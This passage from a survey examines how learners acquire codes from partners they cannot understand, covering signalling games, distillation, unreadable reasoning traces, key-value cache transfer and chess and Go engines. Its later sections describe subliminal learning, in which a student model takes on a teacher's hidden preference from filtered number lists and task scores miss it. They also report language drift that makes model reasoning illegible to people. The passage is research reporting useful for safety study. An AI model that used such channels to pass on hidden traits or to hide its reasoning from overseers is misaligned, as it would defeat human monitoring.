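Forgetting can also prevent a code from starting. *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication* (Blythe and Fisch, 2025) models a large population whose members take turns signalling and interpreting. Each agent remembers which signals went with which meaning. Whenever it assigns a meaning to a signal, its older memories for that meaning lose a fraction λ of their strength. If feedback shows the interpretation was right, the agent adds a new memory of strength 1. Permanent memories of strength α keep the agent from ruling out any signal.

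Starting from random signalling, the population reliably develops a code only if the number of meanings, M, is below 1/(λα). For λ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, which Blythe and Fisch used in simulations, the limit is 2,000 meanings. With more meanings, lucky guesses are so rare that the memory of one fades before another can reinforce it.

Keeping a code is easier than starting one. With these values and 12 signals, the equations imply that an existing code could survive with up to about 6,500 meanings, although each signal would then have to cover hundreds of them. In a small population, random fluctuations can also start a code above the limit. The limit rises when learners forget more slowly, so it depends on their memory as well as on the feedback.

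Blythe and Fisch also object to feedback as an explanation of how language began. If one agent can tell another which meaning it intended, for example by pointing, the two can already communicate that meaning. This is a reasonable objection to many such accounts, but it matters less for a user that can sense results for itself. Such a user can read a thermometer to find out whether the room is warmer, even if nobody can tell it.

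In their alternative model, agents get no feedback, but each begins an interaction with some idea of what the other is likely to talk about, as two people would after hearing a loud crash. A code for any number of meanings can emerge if these expectations overlap enough, likely topics vary from one occasion to another, and agents differ somewhat in their habits. The overlap plays much the same role as the common belief between user and server in the previous section. However, the process relies on differences between many agents who learn from each other, so it is of limited use to one user facing one server.

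### Eight symbols that convey a rule

In the games so far, each signal stands for a state that the sender observes directly. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) instead required neural networks to convey a rule. Capone took the idea from a study in which two people with severe aphasia, a loss of language, worked out a hidden rule from examples and conveyed it by gesture or drawing.

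Capone's networks work with small grids of coloured cells. Each rule applies one to three operations in order, chosen from a set of 30 that includes rotating the grid, letting the coloured cells fall to one side, and changing one colour to another. A *speaker* network receives two to four examples of a grid before and after the rule. It then sends eight symbols from an alphabet of 32, which allows about 1.1 trillion different messages. An *executor* network receives the message and a new grid, and has to apply the rule to that grid. It doesn't receive the examples, so the message is its only information about the rule.

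Although the title refers to reward, only the speaker learns from it. The executor sees the correct output grid after each attempt, and the training adjusts it to make the correct colour more likely in every cell. Capone compared three ways of connecting the speaker to the executor:

- In the *reward* channel, the speaker tries four messages for each set of examples and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The score is the share of cells that the executor gets right, so it is more informative than pass/fail feedback.
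- In the *gradient* channel, the executor's errors pass back through the symbols as a signal that indicates how the speaker should change them.
- In the *continuous* channel, eight lists of 128 real numbers replace the symbols. This shows roughly how well the networks can do without the restriction to symbols.

The reward channel is the most relevant one for a user and a server, because two separate parties don't pass gradients to each other.

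Capone also varied the order of training. In *staged* training, the networks began with single operations, then added pairs and finally triples. In *joint* training, they trained on all three from the start. In *reversed* training, pairs came before single operations.

The test used three-step rules that were not in the networks' training. Capone found that only 100 of the 300 triples of operations set aside for testing gave new rules, because different sequences can have the same effect and the training also included rotated, reflected and recoloured versions of every rule. An answer counted only if every cell was right, and copying the input scored zero.

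| Channel | Order of training | New triples solved |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | staged | 19.2% |
| Gradient | staged | 19.1% |
| Reward | staged | 15.8% |
| Reward | reversed | 3.2% |
| Reward | joint | 2.3% |
| Reward, with a bonus for informative messages | joint | 15.0% |

The symbols cannot have caused most of the failures, since the continuous channel did little better. The results also depended on separately training the part of the speaker that processes the examples, without any labels for the rules. When the speaker had to learn to process the examples and to signal at the same time, it solved only 1.7% of new triples when trained with reward and 7.7% when trained with the gradient.

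The executor relied on the messages. With the reward code, its share of correct cells on unseen pairs fell from 81% to 36% when Capone gave it a message meant for another rule.

In joint training, the speaker ended up sending nearly the same message whatever it saw. This extreme form of the pooling equilibrium sustains itself because an executor that receives uninformative messages learns to ignore them, and the speaker then gains nothing by varying them. Staged training avoids this outcome because a constant message clearly does worse when the task consists only of a few dozen single operations. The outcome never occurred with the gradient channel, which scored between 18.4% and 19.3% in all three orders.

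The bonus in the last row works without staging. For each position in the message, it measures the entropy of the symbols (how varied they are) across many different sets of examples, then subtracts the average entropy for a single set. A tenth of the result is added to the speaker's objective. The bonus is therefore zero if the message is always the same or varies at random regardless of the examples.

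One change to the reward roughly doubled the number of different names the speaker used for the 30 operations, but half the operations still shared one name, and the networks solved only 1.9% of new triples. Across 50 runs of the reward channel, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.92 with how often the message identified the rule.

Capone defines a *constant-message control*, which replaces every message with one fixed message, to show how much an executor can achieve without the channel. Capone reports a control score of 1.3% in a small pilot with two copies of a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Reward alone led to a constant message in this pilot too, even with staged training. With the bonus, the pair solved 6 to 8% of new triples in seven of eight cases.

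Training from reward also worked poorly when there were many rules. Capone trained speakers on between 30 and 319 families of rules from ARC-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. With 239 families, the reward-trained speaker used only about 50 different messages, and its message identified the right family 9% of the time, compared with 42% for the gradient code. Neither doubling the message length nor quadrupling the alphabet size helped.

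This looks like Blythe and Fisch's limit on the number of meanings, but the cause may be different. The number of operations did not predict which sets of rules led to a constant message, and a second set of 17 operations never produced one. Capone tried three other predictors, which also failed. The code was little use in solving the puzzles themselves, since the networks solved easy versions of only three of 80 new families and none at the original difficulty.

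### Coordination without being understood

Capone could measure how much information a message carried about the rule because every rule was on record. Without such a record, researchers usually take successful coordination as evidence that two agents understand each other. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues tested that assumption in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), using a version of the Lewis game in which the sender and receiver are in separate rooms.

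The sender sees a red or green light, and the receiver opens or closes a switch. Neither can see what happens in the other's room, and neither knows which switch position goes with which light. They share only the signal and the reward. The agents take turns as sender and receiver, and gradually favour the uses of each signal that have earned rewards.

After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned the maximum reward. But on average, the receiver acted as the sender would have on receiving the same signal in only about half of the rounds. In about 40% of the 1,000 runs, the two agents' uses of the signals almost always matched, and in another 40% they almost never did.

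The mismatched pairs succeed because each agent can use a signal one way when sending it and another way when receiving it. Suppose a red light requires an open switch and a green light a closed one, and that agents X and Y use the signals "ba" and "di" like this:

| Sender | Light | Signal | Receiver's response | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | red | ba | Y opens the switch | yes |
| X | green | di | Y closes the switch | yes |
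| Y | red | di | X opens the switch | yes |
| Y | green | ba | X closes the switch | yes |

X sends "ba" for a red light, but closes the switch when it receives "ba". If X assumed that Y also used "ba" for a red light, X would wrongly conclude that a red light requires a closed switch. As with the swapped radiators in the cold room, the task never exposes the error.

Adding a third agent exposes the mismatch. X says "ba" for red and Y says "ba" for green, so a newcomer that keeps only one record for each signal cannot respond correctly to both. After another 10,000 rounds with a third agent, the average reward was only 0.80 out of 1. Only the pairs whose codes matched adapted to the newcomer.

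When three agents all interacted from the start, their uses of the signals matched 98% of the time, because a receiver can succeed with two senders only if both use each signal for the same state. The agents also coped well when a fourth joined. But if two of the three never interacted with each other, mismatched codes were as common as with a single pair. Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that shared interpretations are assured only if there are at least three agents and each can interact with every other. They obtained similar results with three states and with unequal rewards.

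A user with one server therefore has no protection against this kind of mismatch. The mismatch could matter if the user passed the server's words on to someone else or used them to infer how the task works.

### Testing a term on events both agents can see

Testing the words directly can reveal such mismatches. Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, propose a procedure that certifies a term for use between two agents only if both apply it the same way to the same observable events.

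The idea comes from W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). Quine imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language and can only observe when they agree or disagree with a sentence. He defined a sentence's *stimulus meaning* as the situations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, together with those that would prompt dissent. In his example, a speaker says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The linguist can establish that the speaker assents to the word whenever a rabbit is present, but not whether it means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", because both would prompt assent on the same occasions.

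Schoenegger and colleagues turn this into a statistical test. Both agents see the same series of events and, for each one, say whether a term applies or give a neutral answer. All answers go into a public record so that others can check the result. The test counts the events on which both agents gave a definite answer, and how many of those led to a contradiction. It uses these two counts to calculate an upper estimate of the true rate of contradiction. The term passes if the estimate is below a chosen threshold and the agents gave enough definite answers.

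With a threshold of 5% and a confidence level of 95%, a term needs at least 52 definite comparisons with no contradictions, or 87 with one, to be certified. Schoenegger and colleagues state that a certified term's true contradiction rate is then below the threshold with at least 95% probability, but this is only approximately right because their formula is an approximation. A term with a true rate just above 5% would get through 52 comparisons without a contradiction about 7% of the time.

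In simulations with six colour terms, two agents with unrelated policies disagreed 40.7% of the time, and restricting them to certified terms reduced this to 1.8%. But in 95 of 100 runs no term passed certification, which left the agents with no terms to use. When the agents differed on only some of the terms, an average of 2.6 terms passed, and disagreement fell from 7.4% to 2.1%.

They also tested two language models that they had trained to apply different content moderation policies. Only the terms "benign" and "sensitive" passed, and disagreement fell from 5.3% to 2.6% on 50 new events. The test was small, and the four terms that failed included "harmful" and "escalate", which a moderator could hardly do without.

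Unlike task success, certification checks each agent's use of a word separately. If X and Y could both look at a red light, one would say that "ba" applies and the other that it does not, which would immediately reveal a mismatch that their rewards never could. But the test requires a shared way to say yes and no, and events that both agents can observe, which the agents in separate rooms lacked. It also assumes that neither agent answers strategically.

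A user who doesn't yet understand a server cannot start with this test, because it cannot yet judge when the server's words apply. It could use the test later, to check an interpreter that has already worked for one goal before relying on it for another. Even then, the test covers only single terms, so two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but disagree about "high-risk".

### When the server does not adapt

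In most of these experiments, both parties change until their habits fit together. A fixed server leaves all the learning to the user, which can make the task easier. Argiento and colleagues mention that, in real life, the sender would probably pick one code and keep to it while the receiver learned to follow it.

In the urn model, a receiver can't get stuck in a partial code if the sender always uses a different signal for each state. Partial codes arise in larger games only because the sender is learning too. With a fixed sender and eight states, only one act ever wins for a given signal, so only that act gains balls. After k wins with that signal, the receiver chooses the right act with probability (k + 1)/(k + 8). It reaches 90% after 62 wins, which takes about 95 attempts on average, and continues to improve after that.

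But this receiver needs a separate urn for every signal, which is impossible when there are a trillion possible messages. In a test closer to that situation, Capone trained a speaker, froze it, and then trained a new executor on its messages. The new executor solved 11 to 12% of new triples with the reward code, compared with 15.8% for the original executor and 0.4% when the messages were shuffled. A new executor can therefore learn most of a fixed code it did not help create.

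The new executor also saw the correct grid after every attempt. With pass/fail feedback, it would have learned only that its answer was wrong, and even a three-by-three grid can be coloured in a billion ways with ten colours. None of these experiments shows that a user could learn such a code from pass/fail feedback alone. The password argument in the previous section shows that some fixed servers would make the search exponentially long.

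The content of the server's messages also matters. When Capone trained new executors on speakers that had come to send nearly the same message every time, the executors solved at most 3% of new triples, even though they saw the correct answers.

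## Language models trained on another model's unreadable output

In the previous section's last test, a new network learned most of a fixed code, but it saw the correct grid after every attempt. Language models can also learn from output that nobody can explain to them. How much they gain depends largely on how much information each example contains.

### How much one example teaches

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. Researchers usually call the model that supplies the output (here, the server) the *teacher* and the model that learns from it (the user) the *student*.

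With pass/fail feedback, the student writes its own attempts, a checker marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The teacher may be the checker, or the student may have to use the teacher's output. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, and Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out that the amount doesn't depend on how many tokens the attempt contains. If the student succeeds once in 100 attempts, a verdict carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because it is nearly always "wrong". A student that never succeeds learns nothing, so, as *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) notes, this kind of training only works for a model that already has some chance of success.

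Imitation trains the student to make each token of the teacher's text more likely. The student can copy the text without understanding it. If the vocabulary has 944 tokens, as in the maze experiment below, a text of 1,000 tokens can carry up to about 9,900 bits. The real figure is lower because the student can already predict many of the tokens. These bits describe the teacher's output, though, and many of them may be irrelevant to the student's goal.

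The third way is to connect the two models, so that numbers computed inside one feed into the other. When the receiving model makes an error, training calculates how a small change to each of those numbers would have affected the error. These *gradients* guide changes to the connection. If 1,000 numbers pass through it, each example yields 1,000 corrections. The other two methods also use gradients to train the student, but those gradients stay inside the student. The gradient channel in Capone's signalling experiment was this kind of connection.

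Some methods, such as on-policy distillation, combine these. The student writes its own attempt, and the teacher then assesses every token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of language models. A model scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition after 1,800 processor-hours of on-policy distillation, compared with 67.6% after 17,920 processor-hours of reinforcement learning.

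### Reasoning traces from the wrong maze

Many language models write out a *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, before they answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a trace has to make sense for a student model to benefit from imitating it.

Their students had to find a legal path through a maze on a 30-by-30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search program, not from a stronger language model. Each line of a trace records a cell that A* considered, its distance from the start and an estimate of its distance from the goal, so a second program can check whether an entire trace is valid.

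Valmeekam and colleagues trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch, each on 500,000 mazes. Some models imitated only the correct paths. Others imitated the A* trace for each maze, followed by the path. A further group received the same mazes and paths, but with the traces shuffled, so that each trace described a search through some other maze. The table shows how often the models found a legal path in 1,000 new mazes of each type:

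| Training mazes | Traces | Tested on mazes without loops | Tested on random walls | Tested on caves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | none | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Without loops | correct | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | shuffled | 83.3% | 0.2% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | correct | 40.8% | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | shuffled | 45.8% | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Training on irrelevant traces helped models at least as much as training on correct ones in nearly every test, and far more than training without traces. Models trained on irrelevant traces never wrote a fully valid trace, even when they found the right path. Models trained on correct traces could also find the right path without a valid trace. In a separate experiment with mazes harder than any in training, only about half of their correct paths came after a valid trace.

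Shuffling only some of the traces gave worse results than shuffling none or all of them. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency affects the student more than their correctness.

The same models then went through a second round of training with pass/fail feedback, which judged only the path and not whether the trace was valid. On mazes without loops, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5% for the model trained on shuffled traces, and from 79.9% to 89.6% for the one trained on correct traces. The model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls also improved, from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that followed a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

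The experiment does not establish what the shuffled traces contribute. They cannot teach the student how to search the maze it is given. But writing a trace gives the student more steps of computation before it answers, and the student may store intermediate results in the tokens. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating reasoning tokens as a record that carries a computation from one step to the next, regardless of what they mean in English.

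It would be wrong to conclude that the content of a trace never matters. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tests a way for a model's owner to stop others from training on its output. The owner rewrites the traces so that students learn little from them. Three students imitated either the original traces, the rewritten ones or the final answers alone, and then solved school mathematics problems from a test called GSM8K:

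| Student | Original traces | Rewritten traces | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7% | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |

These students had already learned English, whereas the maze models started from nothing. That may be part of the explanation, but Valmeekam and colleagues also got broadly similar results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on the mazes. The more important difference is probably that they shuffled their traces at random, while the rewriting was designed to make traces bad for teaching. Imitation can therefore work with traces that make no sense for the problem, but a server can deliberately prevent it.

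### Reasoning that people cannot follow

Some language models write reasoning that is unreadable to people but apparently useful to the model itself. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage from tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The passage includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by a remark about final code steps.

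Sullivan and Koller also summarise a 2025 study by Jose, who found illegible passages within the otherwise valid reasoning of several leading models. Removing these passages made the models perform considerably worse, so the text helped the model that wrote it. In another case they cite, the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. Its developers added a penalty that made the text more readable but lowered the model's performance.

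Sullivan and Koller's explanation starts from the difference between pass/fail feedback and imitation. Under pass/fail feedback, a model that reaches the answer 16 receives the same reward whether it first wrote a clear calculation or nonsense, so its reasoning doesn't have to stay in ordinary language.

To make this precise, they compare the model with an imagined distribution P of what people would write. For a prompt x, let P(z, y | x) be the probability that a person would write the reasoning z and the answer y, and let π(z, y | x) be the probability that the model would. The model's *language drift* on x is

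Σ P(z, y | x) · ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)],

where the sum covers all possible reasoning and answers. The overall drift is the average over prompts. It is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows without limit as the model's probability for something people would write approaches zero.

Pass/fail training provably sets no upper limit on how far a model can drift, whereas imitation does. In imitation, the training text is fixed, and the student cannot move arbitrarily far from it without becoming a worse imitator. A student that imitates an unreadable teacher will therefore stay close to the teacher's unreadable language.

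By a further theorem, any fixed limit on drift also limits the reward a model can earn. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that keeping reasoning readable may have to reduce performance. But their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning. A model earns the most reward by putting all its probability on the best answer. Because people sometimes give other answers, this certainty alone counts as infinite drift, even if every word of the reasoning stays ordinary. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that the reasoning would then have changed its meaning. That may be true if the reasoning now leads to a different conclusion, but not if the model has only become surer of the same one. The DeepSeek result is more direct evidence that readability can reduce performance.

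Their experiment compares the two kinds of training on GSM8K. They trained three small models either to imitate written solutions or to earn a reward for the right answer, with five random seeds per model for each method. To measure how readable the reasoning was, they cut each trace off at ten different points and had three other language models guess the final answer from what remained, without seeing the question.

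| Model | Accuracy after imitation | Accuracy after pass/fail training | Readability difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 24% | 12% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63% | 79% | 0.02 |

A negative number in the last column means the traces from pass/fail training were harder to follow. For Llama and Gemma, these traces were also less accurate, so the unreadable language gave these models no advantage over imitation.

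Qwen could already answer many of the questions before training. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving its answer, whereas the other two models had to find new ways to reach an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift is a side effect of learning something new. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of one model with two others on a single set of problems.

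They also found that Llama and Gemma models given the same pass/fail training, but with different random seeds, followed one another's reasoning less well than models trained by imitation did. Each model's reasoning seemed to have changed in its own way. This finding may matter more to a user that needs an interpreter, because an interpreter that suits one model may fail with another that has the same design and was trained on the same problems.

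### Passing internal states instead of text

A model's internal numbers are even harder to read than its reasoning. As a language model reads, it computes two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, for each token at each layer, and stores them in a *key-value cache*. When it writes, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and takes information from their values. According to the dimensions in *Think Before You Speak* (2026), the cache of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, holds about 74,000 numbers per token. The cache of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, which has fewer layers, holds about 57,000.

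Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained an interpreter between such caches. It is a neural network called an adapter, and it works as follows:

1. Both models read the same question and fill their caches.
2. The adapter pairs the models' layers, starting with the last layer of each. For each pair, it computes an adjustment from both caches and adds it to the receiving model's cache. It can also switch the adjustment off for a particular layer.
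3. The receiving model writes its answer using the adjusted cache.

During training, Fu and colleagues compared this answer with a reference answer and sent gradients back through the receiving model to the adapter. They updated only the adapter. This is the third way of learning, although the reference answers also give the adapter something to imitate. The main experiments used 500,000 general-purpose examples.

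When Qwen3-0.6B received help from the larger Qwen3-4B, the average scores on four multiple-choice tests were:

| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| Small model alone | 37.0% |
| Small model with a text message from the large one | 44.6% |
| Small model with the standard adapter | 51.4% |
| Small model with a more complex adapter | 68.7% |
| Large model alone | 76.6% |

The standard adapter thus gained about 7 percentage points over text, and the complex one 24. But the comparison was uneven, because Fu and colleagues told the large model to write one sentence of background knowledge without giving the answer, while the cache was not restricted in this way and may well have contained the answer. If the large model had been allowed to give its answer in text, the small model could have copied it and scored about 77%. On a set of tasks with long documents, the standard adapter's lead over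 text was only 1.8 points.

Some of the improvement also doesn't depend on the other model. In an experiment with a helper about the same size as the small model, the standard adapter raised the average from 37.0% to 48.0%. When Fu and colleagues replaced the helper with a second copy of the small model, the average still reached 46.4%, so training an adapter accounted for most of that gain. A much stronger helper seems to contribute more, since extra training alone would be unlikely to take the small model to 68.7%.

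When Fu and colleagues replaced the small model's own cache with a translated one, again using the similar-sized helper, the model's average fell to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing. The translated cache was useful only as an addition to the model's own.

The adapter in that experiment had 478 million parameters. Many different settings would presumably work, so its description length could be much smaller than that suggests, but blind search would probably still come nowhere near finding a working adapter. Gradient training can find one because each example provides information about how to improve the adapter. But such training requires someone to read the server's internal states, send gradients through the user, and supply reference answers, none of which is possible when the two parties exchange only messages.

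Later papers differ in how much they translate caches between models. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) notes that copies of the same model can share caches directly, while different models generally need a trained translator. *Think Before You Speak* tries doing without a translator for pairs of different models whose caches have the same shape, such as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, or Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-0.6B. It inserts each model's cache directly into the other. The matching shape makes this possible, but does not guarantee that the numbers play the same role in both models. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) combines several translators because a single one may not have enough capacity.

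In Fu and colleagues' tests, both models saw the whole question. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) studies a problem closer to that of a user who depends on a server's knowledge. Each model has information that the other lacks, and a trained translator has to pass the helper's information to the other model.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

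In all these cases, the student was meant to get better at something. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also pick up traits that seem unrelated to the teacher's output. They called this *subliminal learning*.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. The teacher is a language model with an added instruction, such as "You love cats." It continues lists of three-digit numbers, and the researchers discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and separators. They then train the student, which never sees the instruction, to imitate 10,000 of the remaining replies. Afterward, they ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names the animal in the teacher's instruction.

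In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of replies that named a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the openly available Qwen2.5-7B. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general result for Qwen2.5-7B, though some effects differed in size.

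The teacher and the student normally start as the same model, and a short calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose both start with the same parameters, and further training then changes the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ, which makes it prefer owls. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's output on some input changes with each parameter. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the change by Δ:

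Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, whatever the input. Imitating the teacher on lists of numbers therefore moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, or at least not away from them, and the student may also acquire the teacher's preference for owls. If the student had started as a different model, the same difference in output would correspond to different changes in its parameters, and there would be no reason to expect those changes to produce the same preference.

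This argument covers only one small step of training and doesn't show how far the student moves. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters have changed, but in the standard experiment the teacher has only been given an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation for that case. A *steering vector* is a list of numbers that pushes a model's output towards some trait when added to the model's internal activity. On this account, the instruction acts like a steering vector, and the student acquires its effect by imitating the teacher.

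*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) provides some support for this. It examines 102 teachers made by training Pythia-160M, a small model, to prefer dogs. The preference passed more strongly to students when a steering vector taken from the teacher had more effect on the student's starting model, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Transfer correlated more strongly, at 0.86, with the strength of the teacher's own preference.

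In the same work, the original model wrote an average of 12.8 numbers before it reached the length limit, but the typical teacher stopped after about two. Anyone could have noticed this difference, even though the numbers contained no reference to dogs.

### How fragile the effect is

Work from 2026 shows that subliminal learning is much less general than the first reports may have suggested. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found a meaningful effect in only one of four models when the teacher's trait came from an instruction. Nief and colleagues found no such effect in Llama 3.1.

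Nief and colleagues also found that whether a preference passes to the student depends on the training method. Researchers often use LoRA, which leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and adds a small trainable part. LoRA replaces an original matrix W₀ with W₀ + (α/r)BA, where B and A are narrow matrices, α sets the strength of the addition, and the *rank* r determines how complex the addition can be. A preference for cats passed to the student best at rank 8 and a preference for eagles at rank 64, while very low and very high ranks generally worked poorly. When the researchers trained all of the student's parameters, the effect disappeared.

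The paper's title therefore calls subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA. This fairly describes the results for the open models tested. It may not apply to the OpenAI models, because OpenAI does not publish details of how it trains models for its customers.

The effect also depends on the standing instruction, or *system prompt*, at the start of each conversation. The default prompt for Qwen tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. Nief and colleagues varied this prompt in training and testing, and measured how often students of a wolf-loving teacher named a wolf. The table gives the results at the rank that worked best when the two prompts matched:

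| Prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt named a wolf almost every time under that prompt and almost never under the Qwen prompt. To locate the preference, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA addition on and off at individual tokens. With the Qwen prompt, switching it on only at the word "Qwen" reproduced most of the effect.

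### Changes that the task score does not show

This fragility makes subliminal learning an unreliable way to pass on a trait deliberately, but it also makes the trait easy to miss. The student's score on continuing lists of numbers would not show whether it had picked up the wolf trait, and even someone who asked it about animals could miss the trait by using the wrong prompt.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports an even less noticeable change in students trained only on numbers. Their internal representations of unrelated images moved closer to the teacher's trait. For animals and colours, the average shift was 0.81% after 10,000 lists of numbers and 5.44% after 100,000. The shift was about the same size whether the teacher expressed love or hatred of the trait. Students of teachers that expressed hatred of owls never named the owl as their favourite animal, so asking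 only that question would have missed the change.

The user's sensing has the same gap, because it checks only progress towards the goal. This does little harm in the theory of goal-oriented communication, where the user tries out interpreters, keeps the one that passes its check, and learns little about the server beyond which interpreters passed. Imitation is faster because the user learns far more from the server, but the check does not cover most of what it learns. Pass/fail training also leaves changes unchecked, since the model can change in any way that keeps the final answer right, as the drifting reasoning traces showed. Both problems get worse when the user cannot judge even the main task.

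A user that wants to imitate a server's output may be able to examine it first. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that approximately recovered the teacher's instruction from the lists of numbers. It succeeded even when the data hardly changed the students' behaviour, as with two Llama models. The trait can therefore be present in the data even if a particular student does not acquire it, so testing that student would not show whether another would.

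## Chess and Go players learning from engines they cannot follow

The user here is a chess player who studies with an engine, a program that plays far better than any person. For each position, the engine gives a move, the continuation it calculates, and a score for the resulting position, but no reasons.

In Go, the best programs are far stronger than any human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, which predicts results from differences in rating, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

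### What a result tells the player

Games suit trial and error unusually well. The player and the engine share the rules, so the player can try any move the engine suggests. A player cannot mistake a loss for a win, so the result is a safe form of sensing. A lost game also does no lasting harm, because the player can start another.

But the result comes only after many moves. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) covers 30,995 matches between 357 Korean Go professionals, with an average of 216 moves per match. Each player therefore makes about 108 choices and gets a single win or loss for all of them. A player may play a brilliant opening and still lose because of a blunder at move 150. It is hard to work out which choices deserve credit for a result, a difficulty that machine-learning researchers call the *credit assignment problem*.

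Suppose a new opening move raises a player's chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%. To tell this improvement from luck with reasonable confidence, the player would need about 3,200 games with the old move and 3,200 with the new one. The Korean professionals played about 28 matches a year, so the comparison would take more than two centuries. The same position would also have to keep coming up, which rarely happens in Go after the first few moves.

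An engine rates every move immediately, which gives a player far more information than pass/fail feedback on the whole game. In Go, the rating is usually a *win rate*, the engine's estimate of the probability of winning from that position. After a game, the player can look for a move that lowered the win rate from, say, 60% to 45%, see what the engine would have played instead, and try other moves to see how it would answer them.

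However, the win rate is itself part of the engine's output. A player can partly check it by following the engine's continuation to a position they can judge themselves, such as one where they have won a piece for nothing. If the continuation ends in a position that looks even to the player but that the engine rates as good, the player has to trust the number.

Comparing an engine's ratings with a second engine's can catch some mistakes. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared KataGo's and Leela Zero's predictions of who would control each empty point in 50 positions. The correlation was mostly between 0.70 and 0.98. But both engines learned by playing against themselves, so they may share some mistakes. An engine's wins show that it plays well overall, but they don't show that each of its ratings is right.

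### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found many human chess concepts in its neural network. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

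They represented a concept as a vector, a list of weights for the numbers inside one layer of the network. To find one, they used the tree of possible continuations that AlphaZero searches before it moves:

1. They took the continuation that AlphaZero chose and a worse one from the same tree, and recorded the network's internal numbers at each step of both.
2. They looked for weights that gave the chosen continuation a higher weighted sum than the worse one at every step. If the purpose of a plan was to avoid something, they reversed the comparison.
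3. Among the weights that met this condition, they picked those with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero and removes irrelevant information.

Suppose the layer held only three numbers, which were 4, 7 and 2 in the chosen continuation and 4, 3 and 2 in the worse one. The simplest vector would put all its weight on the second number, but we still wouldn't know what that number means in chess.

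Schut and colleagues looked for advanced ideas in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. Many of the resulting vectors were useless or already familiar, so they applied two filters.

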